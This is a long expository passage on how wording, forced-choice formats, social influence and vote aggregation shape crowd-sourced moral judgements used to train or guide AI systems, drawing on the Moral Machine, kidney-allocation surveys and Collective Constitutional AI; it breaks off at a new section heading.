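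A social cue can change a set of recorded judgements in at least three ways. People may learn from it, since someone who finds that 80% of readers disagree with them might reasonably suspect that they misread the story or overlooked something. People may also want approval and say what the group says while privately disagreeing, as many of Asch's participants did. Finally, the cue may affect who answers, which changes the total even though no individual's judgement has changed.

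A recorded judgement is a sum that includes the person's own judgement and a shift caused by presentation. If people learn from seeing how others judged, their own judgement changes, but a wish for approval adds only to the shift. Turnout changes whose judgements enter the data without affecting either part of the sum.

Chen's experiment comes closest to isolating learning. Participants answered privately, had no contact with the Reddit users and had nothing to gain by agreeing with them. Some may have guessed that the researchers wanted to see a change, but that would not easily explain why people in the minority weakened their views so much more often than people in the majority. The effect on verdicts was about 6 points, compared with about 14 on the video calls, where participants had to speak in front of four actors who had just agreed with one another. Wanting approval may account for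 some of the difference, but so may differences in the dilemmas and the actors' unanimity, since Chen's participants always saw some people on each side. If reading answers on a screen has as small an effect as Chen's results suggest, it is not surprising that a smaller laboratory study failed to find it.

On r/AmItheAsshole, earlier comments can affect the recorded judgements in three ways at once. Commenters may learn from them. Commenters may also side with the likely majority, even under a false name, because whoever writes the winning judgement earns a reputation badge. Other readers may leave without responding because they see that the question is already settled. Asking the same people again in private some weeks later would help to separate learning from the wish for approval, since a changed opinion should last longer than a wish to fit in. The effect on turnout is harder to measure,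 because the comments and votes don't record the readers who left.

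## Answer options, and who is said to act

Commenters on r/AmItheAsshole can blame nobody or ask for more details, but visitors to the Moral Machine had neither option. They saw two possible crashes and were asked to pick one.

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) describes the site and its results. In every dilemma, a self-driving car's brakes have failed. One picture shows what happens if the car stays on course and the other what happens if it swerves. Each outcome kills one group and spares the other. Visitors read the question "What should the self-driving car do?" and clicked on the outcome they preferred. The site showed a written description of the characters only if visitors asked for it. After 13 dilemmas, it summarised their choices and compared them with other people's.

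Between June 2016 and December 2017, 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories made 39.61 million decisions in this way. Researchers have since used such data to build voting rules for self-driving cars, so it matters how these decisions are interpreted.

### How the site built its dilemmas

The site had 20 characters, including a baby in a stroller, an executive, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat. Twelve of the 13 dilemmas in a session tested six contrasts, with two dilemmas for each: women against men, young against old, fit against large, high against low social status, humans against pets, and more lives against fewer. The remaining dilemma was completely random. For a gender dilemma, the software drew between one and five matched pairs, such as a female and a male athlete, and put the women on one side and the men on the other.

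The software also varied which group would die if the car did nothing, whether one group was inside the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. These features combine in 18 ways, so the 1,421,927 possible line-ups give about 26 million dilemmas.

To estimate how much an attribute mattered, Awad and colleagues calculated its average marginal component effect. For age, this is

effect = probability of sparing the younger group − probability of sparing the older group

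averaged over all the other features. Because the software assigned those features at random, younger groups were no more likely than older ones to be in the car's path, for example. The effect for age was 0.49. Every age dilemma set a younger group against an older one, so the two probabilities add up to 1, and visitors must have spared the younger group about 75% of the time. The preference for staying on course was only 0.06, or 53% against 47%. The strongest preferences were for humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Visitors also favoured women, fit people and people of high status, though less strongly.

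These numbers depend on which groups the site set against each other. It later added a few dilemmas with similar groups on both sides, such as men against men. Awad and colleagues left these out of the main results, and expected that giving them equal weight would halve the effects of gender, age, fitness, status and species. The effects would shrink without any change in people's opinions, because respondents can't choose by gender, for example, when everyone in the dilemma is male.

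### What the authors checked

Awad and colleagues tested whether order and layout affected the results. They estimated each effect separately for dilemmas in each of the 13 positions, and for outcomes on the left and right of the screen, and the estimates were very similar. Effects measured on phones, which showed only one outcome at a time, were in the same direction as those measured on desktop computers. So were effects from visitors' first completed sessions, before they had seen how their choices compared with other people's.

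Visitors who opened the written description showed stronger preferences. The drawings may have been hard to interpret without it, but people who opened it may also have differed from those who didn't.

The order check is compatible with the trolley experiments, in which people judged the switch case more harshly after judging the footbridge case. Visitors to the Moral Machine saw a random mix of earlier dilemmas, whose effects could cancel out in the average for each position. Every screen offered exactly two answers, and none of these checks could detect the effect of a feature that all screens shared.

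### When people may choose equality

Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain how self-driving cars should act when they can save only one of two groups. Some participants had to choose, for example, between killing men to save women and killing women to save men. The others could also answer that cars should treat the lives of men and women equally. The forced choices closely matched the Moral Machine's results, with 87.7% choosing to save women. Among participants who could choose equal treatment, 97.9% did.

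Bigman and Gray conclude that the Moral Machine's format made people appear to want discrimination. They argue that if a version forced visitors to choose between black and white people, the totals might reveal a racial bias but would not show that people want racist cars on the road. In another of their experiments, 89.9% of 993 people preferred a car that considered only the situation, such as how many lives were at stake, over one that also considered age, gender and status.

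The 87.7% and the 97.9% are compatible, because someone can think that a car should ignore gender and still choose the women if ignoring gender is not an option. The forced question measures which way people lean when they have to use gender, whereas the other question also measures whether they want to use it. A regulator who saw only the forced answers would learn which way people lean, but not that hardly anyone wants to act on that preference.

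In a reply printed alongside the criticism in *Nature*, Awad and colleagues object that the two unequal options mention killing while the equal one does not. They suggest it would be just as accurate to say, for the equal option, that the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people".

Bigman and Gray had already tried a less flattering wording with 843 people, in which the car decides who to save and who to kill without considering personal features. When the choice involved gender, 92.6% still chose this option. But on half the questions, support for equality was 16 to 27 percentage points lower than with the original wording, and 53.1% now wanted cars to favour people who obeyed the law. Differences between the participants may explain part of the drop, since Bigman and Gray recruited these people from Mechanical Turk instead of using samples that resembled the national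 populations.

Awad and colleagues also argue that visitors to the Moral Machine could have treated people equally. Anyone who thought age irrelevant could have followed another rule, such as always keeping the car on course, and if millions had done so, the age effect would have been close to zero. This shows that the forced format did not make an age preference inevitable. It is weaker evidence that visitors wanted age to count, because to ignore age they would have had to invent their own rule and stick to it while looking at pictures of children and old people.

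Their reply also includes new data from sliders that visitors could set after the dilemmas to show how much each attribute should matter, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. Among 585,531 people, equality was the most common answer for gender and fitness, but not for age, species, the number of lives or obeying the law. The two sets of answers clearly conflicted only on social status, where visitors favoured high-status characters in the dilemmas but chose equality on the slider.

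But each slider started at an estimate of the visitor's own preference, based on the choices they had just made, which could anchor their answers and make the sliders agree with the forced choices. More than 99% of these visitors moved at least one slider, and the pattern was similar among those who had moved the relevant slider. But moving away from an anchor does not remove its influence, as Tversky and Kahneman's wheel of fortune experiment showed.

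In *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman point out that "treat equally" does not specify what a car should do. A car that ignores gender could stay on course, choose at random or alternate between victims from one accident to the next. They offered 102 people one of these rules at a time as the equality option. This table compares the share who chose equality under their wording with the shares in Bigman and Gray's two experiments.

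| Equality option | Man or woman | Young or old |
|---|---|---|
| Treat their lives equally | 97.9% | 77.3% |
| Ignore personal features when deciding who to kill | 92.6% | 61.1% |
| Stay on course, choose at random or alternate | 89.5% | 41.2% |

The participants differed between experiments, and the last row comes from a small sample, so the exact differences are uncertain. But about nine in ten people refused to decide by gender under every wording, which suggests that the Moral Machine found a preference for women largely because it offered only two answers. The preference for the young is more robust. The forced choice probably exaggerated it but did not create it, since most people chose to save the child once the equality option named a concrete rule.

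The share choosing equality also depended on the rule used to apply it. Across all the dilemmas, 76% chose equality when it meant inaction, 67% when it meant choosing at random and 61% when it meant alternating. Some of those who chose inaction may not have cared about equality and may just have disliked the idea of steering a car into somebody.

### What undecided people do when they have to choose

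Wanting equal treatment is a moral position, but some people have no preference either way. Suppose 25% of people would save A, 15% would save B and 60% are indifferent. If everyone has to choose and a share q of the indifferent people pick A, then

reported support for A = 25% + 60% × q

The result depends mostly on people who do not care about it.

| What the indifferent people do | A | B |
|---|---|---|
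| Split evenly | 55% | 45% |
| Leave without answering | 62.5% | 37.5% |
| 70% choose A | 67% | 33% |
| All choose A | 85% | 15% |
| All choose B | 25% | 75% |

Each row would look like a majority view, with no sign that most people had no preference. A wins if more than about 42% of the indifferent people choose it. If five in six choose it, A wins by 75% to 25%, which is close to the Moral Machine's result for age.

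In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) tested whether undecided people choose at random. They asked participants which of two patients should receive a kidney, describing each patient's age, drinking habits and number of young dependants. Sixty participants had to choose a patient in each of 15 pairs, and 62 others could instead flip a coin.

Participants who had to choose gave 751 votes to the more popular patients and 149 to the less popular ones. Those who could also flip a coin gave 581 votes to the more popular patients and 74 to the less popular ones, and flipped the coin 275 times. Splitting the coin flips evenly would give the more popular patients 77% of the votes, but they received 83% when people had to choose. The difference was statistically significant, but the test treated all the votes as independent even though each person cast 15. If the two groups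 were otherwise alike, about 71% of the coin flips would have become votes for the more popular patient.

One of the models that McElfresh and colleagues propose helps to explain this. Each person gives the patients values u(A) and u(B), and, leaving random error aside, flips a coin when

|u(A) − u(B)| < λ

where λ is the smallest difference that the person thinks should decide the matter. Suppose the patients are identical except that A has three drinks a week and B has four. Nearly everyone may value A slightly more, but by less than λ. They will all flip a coin if they can, and all choose A if they can't. McElfresh and colleagues consistently found something close to this. Participants overwhelmingly chose the lighter drinker when they had to choose, but most preferred to flip a coin when they could. A dataset of forced choices would show strong agreement that one extra drink a week should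 cost somebody a kidney.

Allowing people to say they are undecided can even reverse the result. In an invented example from the same paper, X beats Y by 10 votes to 6 when everyone has to choose. With the undecided option, X gets 4 votes, Y gets 5, and 7 people are undecided. Most of the undecided voters must have chosen X in the forced vote, but counting each as half a vote for each side would still make Y the winner.

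Half-votes make sense if people are undecided because the options seem equally good, but people may be undecided for other reasons. When McElfresh and colleagues fitted several models to a larger survey, no single model suited everybody. Some people's answers were consistent with flipping a coin when the patients were nearly equal in value, and others' with flipping when both patients seemed highly deserving. People may also want to avoid responsibility for the decision. The coin flip should therefore have its own label in the dataset, and the survey should preferably ask people why they chose it.

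Without that label, a model's overconfidence can also go unnoticed, because a hesitant person and an overconfident model could make the same forced choice. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) offered the coin flip to people and to language models, and the models rarely chose it. Rewording the option as "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "Both patients are too similar" made little difference. A Claude 3.5 model gave undecided answers more often than the other models, but still much less often than people.

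### Asking about only one of the possible acts

The Moral Machine showed both outcomes, but the usual trolley story describes only what happens if someone hits the switch. Readers then judge whether hitting it is appropriate, and have to work out for themselves what would happen if no one did. *Judging the morality of utilitarian actions* (Kusev, van Schaik and colleagues, 2016) measured how much the answers changed when the story also described the outcome of doing nothing.

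Their one-sided version said that hitting the switch would save five workmen and kill one, and asked for a yes or no. The full version added that not hitting it would save the one and kill the five. Participants then chose between "Sacrifice one workman in order to save five workmen" and "Sacrifice five workmen in order to save one workman". In other versions, the only way to save the five was to push the man. The 299 participants came from an online panel, and each read one version.

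| How the five could be saved | One-sided version | Full version |
|---|---|---|
| Hitting a switch | 45% | 90% |
| Pushing the man | 10% | 77% |
| Both combined | 27% | 83% |

The percentages, calculated from the published counts, are the shares of respondents who favoured saving the five. The combined gap is about 57 points, larger than in the original disease problem.

Kusev and colleagues regard the full version as free of bias and saving the five as the rational choice, but their results establish neither. They changed the description and the question together, so the results don't show which change affected the answers. The questions also differ in meaning. Someone who thinks it wrong to kill the one and wrong to let the five die can answer "no" to the one-sided question but has to name the lesser wrong in the full version, so their two answers can differ without being inconsistent.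 The full version also uses the word "sacrifice" for letting the five die, which makes it sound much like killing them.

Pairing each description with each question would separate the effects of the two changes. Until someone does that, dataset builders should not pool answers to "Is it appropriate to do this?" with answers to "Which of these is more appropriate?", even if the story is the same.

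### Naming a person, a machine or its makers

A question about an act also has to specify who performs it. Chen and Xie (2026), in *The Alignment Target Problem*, varied the agent in a story about a runaway mine train with four miners on board. Diverting the train would save them but kill a miner on the side rail. Each of 1,002 American adults read one of four versions and answered two questions: whether diverting the train (or programming a robot to divert it) was permissible, and whether the agent should do it.

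| Whose decision participants judged | Permissible | Should do it |
|---|---|---|
| A repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| A repair robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| A repair robot programmed by the company's engineers | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| The engineers programming the robot | 62.9% | 65.3% |

Participants judged the repairman and the robot about equally. When the story mentioned that engineers had programmed the robot, support for diverting the train fell by 9 to 10 points. Support was also 8 to 13 points lower when participants judged the engineers than when they judged the robot with no mention of its makers.

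Chen and Xie interpret this as a move away from weighing outcomes and towards moral rules, such as a rule against killing. Participants' written explanations give this reading some support. A language model classified 17% of them as rule-based when the robot appeared without its makers, and 27% when participants judged the engineers. However, the engineers' lower permissibility ratings were only borderline significant, and on the "should" question neither version with engineers differed reliably from the repairman version. In all four versions, most people still favoured diverting the train.

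The equality option, rather than this effect, explains the dispute over the Moral Machine. Moral Machine users decided what the car should do, while Bigman and Gray asked participants how cars should be programmed, which might have made them more cautious. But the participants who had to choose between two groups also answered the programming question, and their results closely matched the Moral Machine's.

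Whether naming the agent is a frame depends on what else changes with the name. Replacing the repairman with a robot changes the facts. People may reasonably expect different things of a person and a machine, so any difference in their verdicts would be part of their moral view. Asking about the engineers also changes the act, because a repairman makes one decision about one train, whereas engineers decide in advance what a robot will do in every similar accident. Chen and Xie suggest that participants may have objected to turning a tragic exception into a standing policy, or to letting a machine make such decisions at all, and neither objection is a mistake caused by wording.

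The programmed robot is harder to classify. Readers presumably know that every robot has makers, even if the story does not mention them. If so, the extra words only draw attention to the engineers, and the drop in support is a framing effect. The kill and save wordings similarly draw attention to different people on the tracks. But "programmed by the company's engineers" may also lead readers to think that someone foresaw this kind of accident and chose who would die. That would be a new fact, and it might be false of a robot that had learned its behaviour from data. Chen and Xie's story did not specify how the engineers had programmed the robot. A follow-up experiment could tell all participants how the robot came to act as it does, and vary only whether the final question mentions the engineers.

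## From individual shifts to aggregate verdicts

Suppose a father reads his teenage daughter's diary because he fears that somebody is bullying her. When the story ends with his fear, exactly half the population thinks he acted wrongly. A second version states the same facts but ends with the daughter finding out, which makes people more likely to call the act wrong. How much this changes the recorded verdict depends on the size of that shift, how many people vote and whether they influence one another.

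Imagine that each person leans to some degree towards or against "wrong", that these leanings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and that people answer "wrong" if their leaning is above zero. The first version of the story centres the curve on zero. The second moves the whole curve up by d, so that

share answering "wrong" = Φ(d)

where Φ(d) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below d. If the push equals McDonald and colleagues' average for valence framing, the share rises to 59% (d = 0.22, corrected for unpublished studies) or 69% (d = 0.50, uncorrected). These shifts of 9 and 19 points are slightly smaller than the 11 and 24 points that come from applying d directly to yes-or-no answers.

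Many datasets store only the majority verdict. This table shows how often that verdict would be "wrong" if the workers were a random sample and answered independently.

| Version of the story | Share answering "wrong" | Majority of 5 workers | Majority of 101 workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Second, d = 0.22 | 59% | 66% | 96% |
| Second, d = 0.50 | 69% | 83% | over 99.9% |

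With the smaller shift, hiring 96 more workers raises the chance of a verdict of "wrong" from two in three to near certainty. This does not make the verdict more correct, because the extra workers all read the same version.

This is an example of Condorcet's jury theorem, by which a majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows, provided each voter is independently more likely to be right than wrong. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) proves it by adding voters two at a time. Two newcomers can change the outcome only if the earlier voters split by a single vote and both newcomers side with the minority. When 59% of people favour "wrong", a pair of newcomers is about 1.4 times as likely to swing the verdict to "wrong" as away from it, so the chance of a "wrong" verdict rises with every pair. The proof applies to whichever answer voters are more likely to give,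 which in the diary case depends on the wording.

A majority label also hides how close the vote was. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives a formula for how far to trust a majority once the votes are in. If each voter picks the better-supported side with probability p, the majority has found that side with probability

1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^m)

where m is the winning margin in votes, assuming that either side was equally likely to be the better supported. With p at 59%, a 3–2 vote gives 59%, which is no better than asking one worker, while a 5–0 vote gives 85%. Both votes would put the same label in the dataset.

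### Clear cases and contested cases

If 90% of people think an act is acceptable, most of them are too far from the line between acceptable and unacceptable for a modest push to change their answer. The next table shows how the same pushes, always against the majority, affect cases with different levels of support.

| Support in the first frame | After a push of 0.22 | After a push of 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
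| 55% | 46% | 35% |
| 60% | 51% | 40% |
| 75% | 68% | 57% |
| 90% | 86% | 78% |

A push of 0.22 reverses majorities of up to about 59%, and a push of 0.50 reverses those of up to 69%. If a dataset's cases were spread evenly from no support to full support, the smaller push would reverse about 9% of the verdicts and the larger about 19%, provided every case was pushed in the same direction. But researchers often prefer divisive cases, and in most of the Reddit stories that Chen and colleagues used, a push of 0.50 against the larger side would reverse the majority.

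Even when the wording stays the same, people also change their answers more often on difficult cases. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeatedly asked 404 people which of two patients should receive a kidney. On average, participants changed between 6% and 20% of their answers to repeated questions, and they did so most often when each patient had several points in their favour. A verdict that changes between two datasets could therefore come from this inconsistency rather than from a difference in wording.

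### Fifty votes with the information of eight

The calculations so far assume that knowing one worker's answer would not help anyone predict another's. If answers have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of votes is

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) derives this from the variance of the total. Correlated errors do not cancel fully, so the total varies more than it would with independent voters. With 50 voters and a correlation of 0.1, the effective number is 50 ÷ 5.9, or about 8.5. The typical error in the percentage is then about 17 points, compared with 7 for 50 independent voters. Adding voters soon makes little difference, because the effective number cannot exceed 1 ÷ ρ, which is 10 in this example. If everyone always votes alike, as in the extreme case in *A Law of Large Numbers for Weighted Majority*, the effective number is 1 even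 with a million voters.

Copying produces this kind of correlation. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) describes an opinion-leader model in which each voter copies one leader with probability π and otherwise follows their own judgement. If the leader is drawn from the same population, two voters' answers have a correlation of π². The correlation reaches 0.1 when only about one voter in three copies the leader.

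A shared frame can have the same effect without any copying. Suppose the organisers toss a coin to choose between the second version of the diary story and one that pushes people equally hard towards "not wrong", and then show everyone the chosen version. Across the two possible outcomes of the toss, answers have a correlation of about 0.03 if the push is 0.22 and about 0.15 if it is 0.50. The effective number of votes therefore cannot exceed about 33 with the smaller push or 7 with the larger. With the larger push, a thousand answers to one wording would be no more informative about opinion across both wordings than seven answers with a separate coin toss for each. Nobody could detect this correlation from the thousand answers alone, because they all come from the same toss.

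### When early votes settle the result

On a public site, visitors may vote one after another and see the running tally. Suppose they follow their own judgement on the diary story until one side is two votes ahead, after which everyone joins the leading side. From a level tally, the next two votes either cancel out or settle the result. If opinion is evenly divided, the result is settled after four votes on average, and within ten votes in 97% of cases. After a thousand more visitors have voted, it looks almost unanimous.

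If the second version of the story has raised the share who think the act wrong from 50% to 59%, "wrong" wins with probability

0.59² ÷ (0.59² + 0.41²) = 67%

That is about the same as with five independent workers, no matter how many visitors vote. In the other third of cases, the site would show an almost unanimous verdict of "not wrong" for the same wording. Herding makes the winning verdict less predictable and the apparent agreement much stronger.

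Real voters don't all back the side that is ahead. If only one visitor in three does so and the rest use their own judgement, an evenly divided population eventually produces a tally of about 67% to 33% in favour of whichever side got ahead. Muchnik and colleagues' experiment with artificially raised ratings showed that early votes do matter in practice.

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) tested how sharing answers affects a group's accuracy. They asked 144 students in Zurich, in groups of 12, to estimate facts such as the number of murders in Switzerland in 2006. Students answered each question five times and earned money for accurate estimates. Between rounds they saw the group's average, everyone's individual estimates, or nothing about the others' answers.

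When students saw other people's estimates, their own estimates moved closer together and they became more confident, but the groups did not become significantly more accurate. The correct answer also tended to end up nearer the edge of the group's range, so someone consulting the group could easily have taken its agreement as a sign of accuracy.

An identity called the diversity prediction theorem explains how this can happen:

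squared error of the group's average = average squared error of its members − variance of their estimates

Suppose the true number of murders is 200 and three students guess 100, 180 and 260. Their average is 180. After seeing one another's guesses, they change them to 160, 180 and 200. Two guesses have improved and none has become worse, but the average is still 180. The range of guesses has also narrowed, so the true figure is now at its edge instead of well inside it.

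Farrell (2011), in *Social influence benefits the wisdom of individuals in the crowd*, pointed out that individual estimates had improved in the Zurich data. Rauhut, Lorenz and colleagues (2011), in *Reply to Farrell*, answered that the theorem predicts this whenever the estimates become less varied and the group's error stays the same. Both were right, because Farrell was concerned with individual accuracy and Lorenz's team with group accuracy.

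Later work challenged the result for groups as well. Becker (2018), in *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds*, argues that the Zurich experiment was too small to detect an improvement. In his own experiments, group estimates became more accurate when everyone had the same number of connections. When one person was at the centre of the network, the result depended on that person's accuracy. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed data on 2,885 participants from four experiments, including the Zurich one. They found that concentrated influence tended to help when the first estimates included a few wildly high guesses, and to hurt when the estimates followed a bell curve.

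These replies count against a general rule against showing voters one another's answers, but they offer little reassurance about moral data. In Becker's model, groups can improve because people with better estimates are more reluctant to change them, which pulls everyone else towards the truth. On the diary story, the most stubborn visitors would also pull the others towards their view, but without a known correct answer, nobody could tell whether this was an improvement. Lorenz and colleagues expected herding to be stronger for opinions than for facts.

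### From choices to weights

Some projects use people's choices to estimate how much each feature of a case matters, and then apply those estimates to new cases. A common method is the Bradley-Terry model, which Keswani and colleagues used for their kidney patients:

ln(probability of choosing A ÷ probability of choosing B) = sum of weight × (A's value − B's value)

The sum runs over all the features, such as the number of dependent children and the years of life a transplant would add. Suppose each child has a weight of 0.4 and each extra year a weight of 0.1, so one child counts as much as four extra years. If A has one more child and B would gain five more years, the sum is 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, and about 52% choose B.

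If the form describes the children as "children who could lose a parent" and this raises the weight of each child to 0.6, the sum becomes +0.1 and 52% choose A. One child now counts as much as six years, and the model will apply this new ratio to patients no voter has seen.

Other influences do not change the exchange rate. A tendency to pick the patient on the left adds a constant to the sum, which analysts can estimate separately if the organisers assign patients to sides at random. If the patient with more children always appears on the left, part of the preference for the left will be included in the weight for children. Careless answers may shrink all the weights by a similar proportion. The model would then predict closer votes, but one child would still count as much as four years.

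Forced choices can lead a model to give weight to a trait that people would rather ignore. When Bigman and Gray's participants had to choose between saving men and saving women, 87.7% saved the women. In the Bradley-Terry model, that result would give gender a weight of ln(0.877 ÷ 0.123), or about 2, the same as the weight of five children in the kidney example. But nearly all participants who could choose equal treatment did so, and the right weight for them would have been zero.

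Weights are also easy to misread as measures of value, when they reflect how often people make a choice. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) warn in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* that if 90% of people prefer a young patient to an old one, the young patient is not therefore nine times as valuable to society. If a frame persuades more people to make a choice, its weight rises even if nobody thinks more is at stake.

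Noothigattu and colleagues later built a decision system from the Moral Machine's data. According to *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022), Edmond Awad, who worked on both projects, said that the site's original purpose was purely descriptive. The system used 18.3 million choices by 1.3 million people to estimate each voter's preferences, then combined them into one model of society's preferences. When a self-driving car faced a dilemma, the system would apply a voting rule to the options to decide what the car should do. Its designers meant it only for emergencies in which every technical solution had failed and the law did not determine what to do.

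The system's designers assumed that an option's appeal varies between voters along a bell curve. The share of voters who prefer A to B is then Φ(A's average appeal − B's average appeal), the same formula as in the diary case. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that, under this assumption, all the usual voting rules select the option with the highest average appeal. The choice among these rules therefore doesn't affect the result, so changing the rule cannot correct a frame that has raised the wrong option's appeal.

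The system also removes the little protection that a small crowd provides. Five workers who read the second version of the diary story would still return "not wrong" about a third of the time. A car that follows the estimated averages would choose the option with the higher average every time, even if the true split were 50–50 and the wording had caused the whole difference. Noothigattu and colleagues quote the hope that "idiosyncratic moral mistakes made by individual humans are washed out in the aggregate". This is reasonable for mistakes that differ from person to person, but averaging would not remove a bias that affected all 1.3 million voters.

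### Starting statements in a public vote

When the public votes on rules for AI, someone has to write the first rules they vote on. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes an exercise in which Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, and the Collective Intelligence Project asked 1,002 American adults to help write a "constitution", a list of principles for training a language model. Participants could agree with a statement, disagree or pass, and then propose their own. They proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, and 275 statements remained after moderation.

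The organisers wrote 21 "seed statements" to get the vote started. In pilot runs without them, people were confused and proposed rules that were unusable for training. Seven seeds drew on Anthropic's existing constitution. Huang and colleagues thought the seeds probably made no material difference, because there were eventually 275 statements and only the first few voters were especially likely to see the seeds.

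The published lists give some reason for doubt. Nine of the 21 seeds reappear almost word for word among the 75 final principles, including the one against endorsing "torture, slavery or cruelty". Five of those nine were based on Anthropic's constitution. Huang and colleagues estimate that the public's constitution and Anthropic's share about half their concepts. The organisers supplied part of that overlap, but only a small part, since five principles out of 75 cannot account for half the concepts.

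The seeds do not seem to have had an advantage in the voting. Nine out of 21 is 43%, and slightly less than half of all statements reached the score needed for inclusion. Participants might also have proposed many of the same ideas themselves, as several did with rules against racism and harm. But they had to vote on 30 statements, or on all available if there were fewer, before adding their own. The first participants therefore read all 21 seeds before writing anything. If the site showed statements at random, even a late participant who cast the average of 34 votes would have seen two or three seeds. Seeds could also have influenced later participants indirectly, through the statements that early ones wrote.

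Seeds can also affect how divided the public appears. Huang and colleagues report that people mostly agreed about how AI should behave. They give two examples of conflicting statements that failed for lack of agreement between groups. Both were seeds, one favouring the common good over individual rights and the other favouring individual liberty over collective welfare. With more seeds like these, the same public might have looked more divided. Running several copies of the exercise with different seeds, and randomly assigning participants to them, would show how much the seeds matter.

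The wording of each statement also affected its chance of success. A statement needed more than a simple majority to pass, although *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls the process a kind of majority rule. The organisers used voting patterns to sort participants into two groups, then multiplied the two groups' rates of agreement with each statement. They kept statements that scored at least about 0.72. A statement with 85% support in one group and 80% in the other scored 0.68 and failed. If a friendlier wording had pushed both groups by d = 0.22, support would have risen to about 90% and 86%, and it would have passed with 0.77. Large majorities protect a verdict from framing when the threshold is 50%, but less so when it is this high. Since the median score was 0.70, many statements were probably close enough to the threshold for wording to decide whether they passed.

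A single principle can visibly change a model's behaviour. The public's constitution included "Choose the response that is least scary", and the model trained on it declined to tell a very scary story about death, while a comparison model trained on Anthropic's constitution told one. Huang and colleagues chose prompts they expected to bring out differences, so this example does not show how often such differences occur in ordinary use.

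The organisers also changed some wording after the vote, because the training method needed instructions for choosing between two responses. One participant had written "Never sexually harass", which moderators expanded to "The AI should never sexually harass users" before others voted on it. Under the final principle, the model had to choose the response "least likely to be viewed as sexual harassment by users". This made the rule depend on how users would see the AI's behaviour, which was not part of the statement participants had approved.

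## Experiments and statistics that detect the effects

Researchers can compare two versions of a case by giving them to different people or to the same people at different times. They also need to know how often people change their answers when the case stays the same.

### Comparing people who saw different versions

A researcher could test whether people judge the father who read his daughter's diary more harshly when the story ends with her finding out. She would write two versions that state the same facts but end differently, have software randomly assign each worker to one, and compare the share in each group who answer "wrong".

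Random assignment matters because the crowd varies. If the first version ran on a Monday morning and the second on a Saturday night, one group might include more parents than the other. When chance decides which version each person reads, the groups differ only by luck and by version, and a statistical test can show how large a gap luck would usually produce. The comparison can still go wrong if one version makes more people quit. For example, parents might abandon the story when the daughter finds out. The researcher should therefore count everyone who started, including those who never answered.

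A gap of 20 points between the groups shows that *at least* 20% of people would change their answer in the other frame. McDonald and colleagues criticise Demaree-Cotton for treating such gaps as the total share who would change, which led her to conclude that about 80% of people's judgements would stay the same.

Medical researchers have the same problem, since no patient can both take a drug and go without it. Ciocănea-Teodorescu, Gabriel and Sjölander (2025), in *Sensitivity analysis for the probability of benefit in randomized controlled trials*, give the limits for a yes-or-no outcome. In the disease problem, let p₁ be the share who choose the certain programme when they read about lives saved, and p₀ the share who choose it when they read about deaths. The share who would choose it *only* when they read about lives saved must then satisfy

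max(0, p₁ − p₀) ≤ share ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀)

With Tversky and Kahneman's 72% and 22%, the share is between 50% and 72%. Its exact value depends on how strongly a person's answers to the two wordings are associated, which Ciocănea-Teodorescu and colleagues express as an odds ratio. An odds ratio of 5 means that the odds of choosing the certain programme under one wording are five times as high for people who would choose it under the other wording as for people who would not.

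| Relation between a person's two answers | Certain programme only for "saved" | Certain programme only for "die" | Would change their answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody moves against the trend | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Odds ratio of 5 | 52% | 2% | 54% |
| Unrelated | 56% | 6% | 62% |
| As opposed as possible | 72% | 22% | 94% |

All four rows fit the published percentages equally well. The upper rows are more plausible, because someone who prefers certainty under one wording probably prefers it under the other, but the same design could not confirm this however many people took part.

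Ratings raise the same difficulty. If the average rises by one point, everyone may have moved by one point, or a quarter of people may have moved by four and the rest not at all. McDonald and colleagues list this among the questions that only within-subject experiments can answer.

### Asking the same people twice

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021) argue in *Moral framing effects within subjects* that between-subjects designs alone cannot establish the extent of framing effects. They tested four types of framing on the same participants and concluded that the results strengthen the case that some moral judgements are unreliable.

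Leaving a week or two between the versions makes it harder for people to remember and repeat their first answer. Landy (2023) used this design to study one of the reversals that appear when the task changes. His 134 students attended two sessions about two weeks apart. In one they chose between acts of killing or rated them, and in the other they did a matching task, in which people typically supply a number that would make two options equally good. Their average score for favouring a direct killing that saved many people was 0.86 in the matching task and 0.53 in the other tasks. The published standard deviations imply that students' scores in the two sessions correlated at only about 0.2, so their answers in one format would hardly have helped to predict their answers in the other.

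Some people change their minds over the two-week delay anyway, so a researcher needs a control group that reads the *same* version twice. Suppose opinion on the diary story is evenly divided, and people's leanings drift enough for 14% of the control group to change their answers. If the second version shifts everyone's leaning by d = 0.22, the answers of 1,000 people in each group would change roughly as follows.

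| Versions read | Changed to "wrong" | Changed to "not wrong" | Total changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, then first again | 70 | 70 | 140 |
| First, then second | 122 | 35 | 157 |

The direction of the changes reveals the effect of the wording much more clearly than their number, which is similar in the two groups (157 and 140). In the control group the changes cancel out, while in the other group the share answering "wrong" rises by almost 9 percentage points.

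When social cues contradict each person's earlier answer, as Bocian's actors did, changes in opposite directions can cancel out. Researchers should therefore compare the total number of changes, in either direction, with the total in a control group.

### Counterbalancing the order

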